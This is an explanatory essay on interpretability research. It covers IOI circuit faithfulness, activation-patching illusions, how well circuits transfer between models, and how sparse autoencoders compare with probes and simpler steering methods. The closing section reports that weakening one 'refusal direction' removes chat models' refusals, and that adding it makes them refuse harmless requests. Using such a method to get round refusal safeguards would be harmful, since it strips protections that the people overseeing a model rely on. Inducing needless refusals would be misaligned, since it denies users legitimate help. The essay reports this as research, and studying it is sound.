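*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also argues that averaging over examples can merge several mechanisms into one circuit if the model solves some examples differently from others. Its method sorts the examples into clusters and finds a circuit for each cluster. In one case, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit didn't handle three-operand problems. The paper cites other work from 2026 that found multiple circuits for IOI. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so their circuit may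 fit some of those templates better than others.

### How much a faithfulness score depends on the test

S2 hacking came from one decision about how to disable the rest of the model, and there are many such decisions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to disable whole components or single connections between them;
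- what to put in their place, such as zeros, random noise, an average, or activations from another prompt;
- whether to do this at every token or only at some;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, including those of IOI, greater-than and the docstring task, and no two had made the same six choices.

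Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling heads. This is more lenient than testing the connections themselves, because information can still pass between two heads in the circuit through a connection outside it. The result also depends on what replaces a disabled head's output. Averages keep what the prompts have in common, whereas zeros remove that as well and can put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

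Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for IOI and other known circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a web page that assesses well-known interpretability claims, the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score applies only to replacement by averages and drops below 50% under other methods.

This doesn't make the circuit wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that how a researcher disables the rest of the model helps define the task the circuit has to perform. A circuit that chooses between two names, given that a name is due, can do well when the disabled parts are set to their average values, which preserve that context, but badly when they are set to zero, which removes it. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, and comparing it with a score of 60% from another paper is of little use unless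 both papers used the same test.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times and ran an automated search for a circuit each time. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across the study's three models and three tasks was 0.56, the score for two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 of them. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

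Circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets of the same kind (0.79 on average) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When measured exactly, the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied between prompts by about half its average size. The rest comes from the gradient-based estimates that most automated methods use because measuring every connection exactly is slow. Those estimates often varied by more than their average.

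The study's most extreme results came from the instruction-tuned Llama model, where changing the search settings produced IOI circuits that overlapped with the most typical one by as little as 7%. This is weak evidence about whether Llama has a stable mechanism, because the searches failed to find a good circuit under any setting. The circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also concede that they counted every connection equally, which could hide a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between circuits.

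Circuits in GPT-2 small were noticeably more stable than those in the two Llama models. Newcomers who learn automated circuit-finding on GPT-2 small will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the tools are on newer models.

### When patching succeeds for the wrong reason

Activation patching can mislead even when the model's answer changes exactly as expected. The basic method replaces a component's whole output. A finer version replaces only the part that lies along one direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), in the hope that this direction represents a single feature, such as which name came first. If $a_A$ is the activation on the prompt that supplies the new value and $a_B$ is the activation on the prompt being changed, the patched activation is

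$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the answer can then switch even if the model does not store the feature along $v$. This can happen when $v$ mixes two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, which means that it differs between the two prompts but no later part of the model uses it. The other is dormant, which means that it could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it normally plays no part in the task.

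Two invented vectors, $a_A = (2, 0)$ and $a_B = (-2, 0)$, illustrate how the mixture works. The first number in each is the component along the disconnected direction, and the second is the component along the dormant one.

| Direction patched | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected only | (2, 0) | None, because no later part uses the first number |
| Dormant only | (−2, 0) | None, because 0 replaces 0 |
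| Halfway between the two | (0, 2) | The answer changes |

In the last row, the patch gives the dormant direction a value it doesn't take on either prompt. This changes the answer through a route the model wasn't using, but the researcher sees only that the answer changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to search for an effective direction in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to IOI. The search still found a direction that appeared to carry the position of the names. This can happen because each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

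One could defend such a direction if the layer really contained two directions that both carry the feature and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could happen occasionally. But their argument predicts such a pair in practically every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature, and they don't find it plausible that models contain so many.

Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion outside IOI, when they studied how models recall facts. It may explain why other researchers had been able to change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. The edit could have worked by activating a dormant direction.

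### What recurred in other models

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* distinguishes five senses in which two models might have "the same" circuit. Parts of the two models might do the same job, form at the same stage of training, be in similar layers, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions in the space of possible weights. A finding can transfer in one of these senses and not in others.

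The best evidence that functions transfer comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The paper used Pythia's saved checkpoints to trace circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned IOI. In the others, name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the model learned the task, and model size made little difference.

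Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the 160-million-parameter model by hand and devised a score for each of its steps. The score for the last step, for example, compares the effect of disabling the name-mover and copy-suppression heads with the effect of disabling everything that could influence the answer at that point. In larger models and at other checkpoints, the scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Every model they scored had name movers that relied on S-inhibition heads, much as GPT-2 small does.

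Pythia differed from GPT-2 small in some details. Its copy-suppression heads correspond to GPT-2 small's negative name movers but, unlike them, help the model by making the wrong name less likely. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones did.

These conditions favoured finding agreement, because all the Pythia models share a design and a training set, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could already do. They warn that a harder task might have more than one solution, so different models could learn different ones.

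Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* tested how much the development of previous-token heads depends on a model's random starting weights. It used 36 existing Pythia models: nine copies with different starting weights at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

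The heads' locations were much less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, some copies had them mainly in layer 3 and others in layer 4, and agreement between model sizes was even lower. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't establish that they had the same function in every model.

Backup heads may also occur beyond GPT-2 small. Some researchers suspected that GPT-2 small had them only because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and could therefore favor redundant heads. GPT-Neo is a similar model apparently trained without dropout. In one informal test, four heads in the same layer of GPT-Neo showed the attention pattern of induction heads, but three of them slightly hurt the model's predictions. When the researcher switched off the fourth, the other three improved the predictions instead. This compensation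 was weaker than in GPT-2 small, but it suggests that dropout isn't the whole explanation.

### What changed from one model to the next

Head numbers don't transfer between models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The head that performs a given function can also change as a model trains. Tigges and colleagues describe a head in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia that became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over that function. Memorising the 26 heads identified in GPT-2 small therefore teaches a newcomer about only one set of weights.

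Circuits also tended to be larger in larger models. For IOI, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.72.

It is less clear whether the same types of head matter equally in every model. Xu (2026) argues in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that they don't. Xu studied Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 7 billion in total. In each model, Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, disabled one type at a time, and measured the change in IOI accuracy, shown below in percentage points.

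| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads disabled | Name movers disabled | S-inhibition heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90 | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 88 | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 59 | +26 | −18 | +1 |

On these numbers, each model depends mainly on a different type of head. Xu found similar variety on three other tasks, including greater-than.

The table exaggerates the differences, though, because Xu counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the right name above all other tokens. OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it ranked another token, such as a function word or punctuation mark, above both. Disabling its S-inhibition heads had no effect on accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads clearly help the model choose between the names.

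Backup heads also make the table harder to interpret. GPT-2 small has them, so name movers might have looked unimportant by Xu's test even in that model, where researchers first described name movers. In Pythia, disabling the name movers alone did no damage, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

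Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' 99.3% and with the results of Nainani and colleagues, who used similar sentences. Xu chose names that are single tokens for the other three models and may not have checked them for GPT-2, which could explain the conflict. The most likely conclusion from the whole study is that heads with these attention patterns exist in all three models but vary in importance.

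*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes differences between circuits to the design of the attention heads. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one to determine how much to attend to each, then outputs a mixture of those positions' values. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set, a memory-saving design called grouped-query attention. Venkatesh disabled heads in order of importance and compared how many had to be disabled before each model lost 80% of its performance.

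| Task | Pythia (three sizes) | Qwen2.5 (three sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all sizes know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Pythia models range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion. The two families differ from each other much more than models within each family do, and Venkatesh concludes that large models with shared keys and values may be easier to study than people assume.

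That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If disabling one set of keys and values in Qwen affects six or seven heads, then "one head" is a bigger unit there than in Pythia, which would explain some of the contrast. Also, in the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI and the one for factual recall were both in the first layer, where damage could spoil almost anything the model does. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from the middle layers, which wouldn't reveal such general damage. A better control would be to check whether the damaged model could still predict ordinary text.

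Pythia also barely preferred the right name in these experiments, with logit differences of 0.29 to 0.55, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in a Pythia model on similar sentences. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require matched models trained with and without them. Still, many newer models share keys and values across heads. GPT-2 small doesn't, so people who work only on it never have to decide what counts as one head.

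A tool that works on one model can fail on another of similar size and age. The logit lens is a quick way to follow a model's progress towards an answer. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer, applies the matrix that the model uses only at the end, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In GPT-2, this gives fairly sensible guesses that improve from layer to layer. In the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about as big as GPT-2 small, it gives very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The lens works somewhat better on larger GPT-Neo models.

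The information is probably there in a form that the lens can't decode. The results reportedly become sensible if the researcher also runs the model's last layer before applying the matrix. The vectors that represent GPT-Neo's tokens can be misleading too. Most pairs point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), because all the vectors contain the same large constant. Subtracting it lowers the average to about 0.002. A newcomer who had only used GPT-2 small could easily mistake either quirk for a discovery about GPT-Neo, or for a bug.

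### The case for a shared test case

Researchers found most of the faults described above because so many people had studied the same circuit. Nainani and colleagues could identify S2 hacking because Wang and colleagues had already described what each of the 26 heads was supposed to attend to. Makelov and colleagues had reason to distrust the direction they found in an MLP layer because that layer had almost no role in the published circuit. They also used the circuit to infer where the model should store the position of the names, found a direction there, and confirmed with further experiments that the model did use this one.

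Miller and colleagues chose the IOI circuit as their main case study because it was the most studied in any language model. Working on a shared task made it easier for researchers to recognise a problem in the method, since a strange result on a task that only one group studied could have been peculiar to that task. They could then look for the same problem elsewhere, as Miller and colleagues did with the docstring circuit and Makelov and colleagues did with factual recall.

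Newcomers contributed to this. Makelov and Lange listed the mentoring programme MATS as their affiliation when they published the illusion. Working on the standard task and model, they found that the usual method could give misleading results.

This defence is limited because the published circuit is still an imperfect answer key for automated methods. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to contain a known IOI circuit. Casper proposed a similar test in 2023, using two small networks trained on labelling rules that only Casper knew. Participants had to recover the rules and explain how the networks carried them out. Both tests have a true answer, but their networks are less natural than GPT-2 small.

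A shared test case also can't reveal problems that it doesn't contain. IOI requires only a one-token answer, so it can't show how well a method works on long answers. Experiments on GPT-2 small alone could not have shown that automatically discovered circuits are less stable in Llama, or that the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo. Researchers learned this by trying a familiar task or tool on an unfamiliar model, roughly as Nanda's guides had recommended.

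The corrections also took time. The illusion paper appeared a year after the IOI paper, Miller and colleagues' paper after 20 months, and Nainani and colleagues' after two years. In the meantime, other researchers relied on the circuit and its 87% score. To find out how much damage this did, someone would have to check which conclusions in the papers that used either one change under a stricter test. A method that ranked well only because it matched the published heads might rank lower, whereas a paper that used IOI only to check its code would probably be unaffected.

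## How sparse autoencoders became popular and how they fared against simpler methods

A shared method can mislead more people than a shared circuit, because researchers keep using the method when they move to a new model or task. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good case to examine. They became very popular within about a year of two papers on them, and several groups then compared them with simpler tools.

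### How the method spread

The basic idea of sparse autoencoders was more than a decade old by 2023. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace it to lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. Garriga-Alonso explains that interpretability researchers turned to it because they needed another way to find directions that represent simple concepts. In the networks that Chris Olah had studied earlier, some directions were more likely than others to represent such a concept, but a transformer's residual stream has no such privileged directions.

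Working with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first took money and hardware. Cunningham and colleagues had computing resources through the research group EleutherAI, credits from OpenAI for labelling features automatically, and several grants. In 2024, Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small spared newcomers most of that expense. Gemma Scope then did the same for Gemma 2, including the version with 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope with more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, which no student project could have obtained. Llama Scope covered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the abstract of the talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) called the method "a big focus" of recent work and promised to assess the evidence for it.

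Meanwhile, researchers kept redesigning the SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Several changed the rule that determines which directions are active and how strongly.

One reason for the changes was a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation has size $a$ and lies exactly along one direction in the dictionary. The SAE should give that direction a coefficient of $a$, but training minimises

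$$(a - c)^2 + \alpha c,$$

which is smallest at $c = a - \alpha/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the coefficient comes out as 1.75. The penalty therefore shrinks even the directions that the SAE needs.

Gated SAEs (May 2024) fix this by determining whether a direction is active separately from how strong it is. JumpReLU (July 2024) learns a threshold for each direction and leaves coefficients above it unchanged. TopK (June 2024) keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token, so the researcher can set the sparsity exactly. The table shows what three of the rules do to the same invented coefficients (2.0, 0.9 and 0.3).

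| Rule | Coefficients afterwards |
|---|---|
| ReLU, after subtracting 0.5 to remove weak activity | 1.5, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 |
| TopK, keeping one | 2.0, 0, 0 |

TopK gives a simple token as many directions as a complicated one. BatchTopK (July 2024) shares the budget across a batch of tokens. If one token's largest coefficients were 2.0 and 0.9 and another's largest was 0.4, a total budget of two would keep the 2.0 and the 0.9 and leave the second token with no directions.

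Other changes dealt with different faults. "Ghost grads" was a training trick to revive directions that had stopped activating. Matryoshka SAEs (December 2024) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to preserve broad directions, which specialised directions can partly absorb in an ordinary SAE. For example, a direction for words that begin with E might not activate on "elephant" because a direction for elephants already covers it. Anyone using the first direction to find words beginning with E would then miss some.

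It is less clear whether the new designs made SAEs more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared all eight designs as inputs to classifiers, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Earlier papers had mostly judged SAEs by stand-in measures such as reconstruction error.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has also found the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other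 three only 7% to 9%. Real activations may not be built from directions in this way, so the percentages can't be applied to real models, but the experiment shows that SAEs with equally good reconstructions can differ greatly in how many true directions they recover.

### Tests on probing

A classifier built on SAE features needs labelled examples, just as a linear probe does. The features might still help the classifier, because each one is supposed to correspond to a single concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as detecting front-page headlines and checking whether one sentence follows from another. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1.

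For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. To imitate a real user, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

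With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the conditions in which they expected a head start to matter most:

- as few as two training examples;
- classes of very unequal size;
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples;
- test data that differed systematically from the training data.

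SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of them. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on French translations. A user reading its label would have expected it to detect the concept of a living room, but it was closer to a detector for the English phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. SAE probes that could use the whole text beat ordinary probes limited to the last token on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues are more cautious about such disagreements, because the studies also differ in their models, data and ways of choosing features.

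In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team wanted detectors that would still work on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs. This agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' result, but the two aren't fully independent, because Nanda was senior author on that study and also led the DeepMind team.

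### Tests on steering

Golden Gate Claude had made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways to make a model bring up a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them, such as one that only repeats the word "bridge", scores zero overall.

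The simplest alternative was the difference in means, a steering vector made by subtracting one average from another. Wu and colleagues computed it for each concept from 72 examples that contained the concept and 72 that didn't. They also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
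| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

The SAEs did worse than the difference in means at both detecting concepts and steering the model, and asking the model in a prompt steered it far better than either. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well.

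Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns. They accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' low scores. The detection results support this, since using labelled examples to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. However, choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and counting words worked about as well for detection.

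A later test avoids the problem of labels. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to make a Llama 3.1 model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. They used 70 questions in 32 languages and combined ratings for answering in the right language and for relevance. The difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 on average. A version that took the difference between SAE coefficients scored 42.3, well below the 67.7 for an English instruction such as "Respond in German". The difference in means beat the SAE version in all 32 languages, though only narrowly in Tibetan, where both nearly always failed.

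The two methods are closely related. An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, so the difference between the average activations for two languages is

$$\Delta x = W\,\Delta c + \Delta e,$$

where $W$ is the decoder and $\Delta c$ is the difference between the average coefficients. The plain method pushes along the whole of $\Delta x$, and the SAE version pushes only along $W\,\Delta c$. At any one layer, then, the directions differ only by what the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the SAE had little text in a language during training, that missing part could be large. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, and the uneven results fit it. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, compared with 97.6 and 96.9 for the plain difference.

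Gurgurov and colleagues could try the plain difference at any of the model's 32 layers, but they had SAEs for only five. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the plain method did best at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, so the 42-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of using an SAE. An SAE at some untested layer might have done better. But layer 20 was one of the five with an SAE, and the SAE version did no better there than at layer 25.

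### Choosing better features to steer with

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that Wu and colleagues had steered with many of the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to something in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes next, and few do both. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". When it was amplified, the model eventually repeated "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

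Their quick test for a useful feature starts with a list of the tokens that the feature's direction should promote. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and check whether the top token on the list becomes likely. Features that passed a strict threshold scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the larger Gemma model in *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs there, and 0.322 and 0.158 for the difference in means. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

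Selection explains only part of the gain. Arad and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without a filter, so something else in their set-up also helped. Filtering out features also removes concepts from the SAEs' test. In their wider sample, even a much looser threshold removed about 60% of features. The rival methods' scores cover the full list of concepts, including any that the filter removed for the SAEs. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't skip it just because its feature works badly.

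Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched features to these tags and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. With these labels, SAE steering came close to Wu and colleagues' LoRA score on several forums. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and remained ahead. The approach needs a large labelled dataset, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, better suited to checking whether a label is right than to use in products.

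Choosing SAE features and tuning their steering strength were still open problems in autumn 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice. It suggests adding related features whose directions are similar to a probe's, so the simpler method helps to choose the SAE features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, note that each feature also needs its own steering strength, which researchers normally find by trial and error. The crowding around a feature in the dictionary partly predicts how hard the feature will be to steer. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, though, it predicted only whether a feature would respond at all, not how much steering it would take.

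### Good scores from random networks

Another worry is that SAE features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Researchers often have a language model write an explanation of each feature, then test whether the explanation can be used to identify text that activates the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from the trained models.

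The features still differed. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which probably reflects more abstract concepts. The explanation test gives sophisticated features no more credit than simple ones, so its average score doesn't show this difference. Garriga-Alonso reads the result mainly as evidence that automatic explanations are still poor, and expects them to get better as the models that write them improve.

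Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, each direction could move a limited distance from its random starting point. The table compares their partly random SAEs with normal ones on real activations.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
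|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The mild version still left the SAE plenty of room to learn something real. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could also reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, and a space with thousands of dimensions offers many such directions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the four measures than against SAEs. If the measures barely separate a restricted SAE from a normal one, a small gain on them doesn't show that a new design finds better features.

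### Unknown concepts and attribution graphs

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, say that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is already known, such as probing and steering, and needn't discourage anyone from using SAEs to find unknown concepts. For example, an auditor could look for unexpected features that bias a model's decisions, or a medical researcher could look for features that predict patients' health. A linear probe needs labels, so it isn't a direct competitor for this purpose.

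Kantamneni and colleagues' results give this some support. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, they noticed that one of the most informative SAE features responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about how AI writes. Another feature led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could have revealed both problems. But they noticed both first with the SAE, and the single grammar feature did much better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

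These examples don't show how SAEs compare with other exploratory methods, such as clustering activations or having a language model read the data. To test this fairly, researchers could hide known problems in several datasets and give separate teams the same amount of time to find them, each using a different method.

Probes also can't replace SAEs in attribution graphs, which show how features in one part of a model influence features in another and, eventually, the answer. An incomplete reconstruction could ruin such a graph, and Garriga-Alonso says that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. Samuel Marks and colleagues addressed this problem by including the error $e$ as a separate node. If most of the influence on an answer passes through that node, the researcher knows that the SAE has missed something important, but not what it missed. Anthropic used this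 approach for its large study of circuits in one of its Claude models.

Garriga-Alonso concludes that giving up on SAEs would be an overcorrection, because a fair proportion of their features are interpretable and no other method has come closer to breaking a model's activations down into concepts. He thinks better engineering could help, for instance by letting an SAE use earlier tokens to determine which directions are active. His argument is mostly about the promise of SAEs, and he admits that they never helped with his own research, which used small networks he could analyse by hand. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe if the property is known, and choosing an SAE when a reusable list of features would help with many different questions.

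### Whether the crowd delayed the comparisons

In the 16 months or so between the first of the 2023 papers and *AxBench*, researchers published seven further designs but few tests of whether SAEs beat simpler tools at practical tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped on such a task and two in which they had not. In one of the three, SAEs beat the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns used in code.

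The baselines were old and inexpensive. Researchers had used linear probes for years, and the difference in means only requires subtracting one average from another. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so the 72,000 training examples for one layer would have cost under five dollars. The delay in comparing sparse autoencoders with these baselines therefore seems to have had more to do with what researchers chose to measure. Reconstruction error and automatic explanations gave researchers numbers to improve, and a newcomer could publish a better activation rule without asking what the features were for. This fits the definition of monoculture well, because a flaw in the shared measures could mislead most people working on the method.

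But having so many researchers work on SAEs also made the tests possible. Wu and colleagues needed SAEs for a model that could follow instructions, and they preferred models that already had them. Their paper, *AxBench*, appeared about six months after the Gemma Scope SAEs. Almost nobody followed up the 2021 paper on a similar technique, so nobody discovered that technique's limits then. Newcomers also helped to find the limits of SAEs, since Kantamneni and colleagues did their study within the MATS mentoring programme.

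The use of GPT-2 small explains little of the SAEs' poor results. One of the two early negative results did come from that model. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that open SAEs for GPT-2 small were worse than the model's individual neurons at separating facts about geography. But the later failures were on Gemma 2 and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters, so a newcomer who had avoided GPT-2 small would have met the same problems.

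Results from a very small model were falsely reassuring in one case. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a version that had random weights, and the explanation scores for the two clearly differed. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but it narrowed as model size increased to 6.9 billion parameters. If researchers had repeated the comparison on a large model in 2023, they might have learned more than a year earlier that the scores were unreliable.

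The negative results also depend on a shared default. Wu, Kantamneni, Arad, Jørgensen and their colleagues all relied on Gemma Scope, so a defect in that release could have distorted several of the best-known comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the risk by repeating their main tests with Llama Scope, and Gurgurov and colleagues used SAEs from a third group. For steering towards concepts in English, however, the evidence on both sides still comes largely from one family of models and one set of SAEs.

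## Newcomers who moved to other models and methods

Some newcomers moved on from GPT-2 small and IOI early. Four of their projects, on refusal, emergent misalignment, written reasoning and secret words, became well known. Nanda's 2025 guide lists all four among its suggested starting points for beginners. How new the lead authors were to interpretability, and where they had started, is only partly known.

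### Refusal

Chat models usually decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this behavior in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found one direction in each model's residual stream that strongly influenced refusal. Weakening this direction made refusals rarer, and adding it made a model decline harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

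Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction with a difference in means, one of the methods that takes the least compute. To see which attention heads contribute to the direction, they measured how far each head's output points along it. This is the same calculation as direct logit attribution, which learners meet in the TransformerLens demo, except that the refusal direction replaces an answer token. They did their exploratory work in TransformerLens and ran the main experiments with general-purpose libraries. This shows that people who used TransformerLens weren't limited to its default model, though it doesn't prove that Arditi and colleagues had learned from its demos.

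Arditi gave "Independent" as an affiliation, which could describe a beginner or someone with years of experience. Arditi and Obeso started the project in SPAR, a mentoring programme, under Nina Panickssery, who had suggested looking for such a direction. Arditi then continued it in MATS under Nanda. They had grants and donated computing, so they didn't face the hardware limits of a beginner with a free Colab account.

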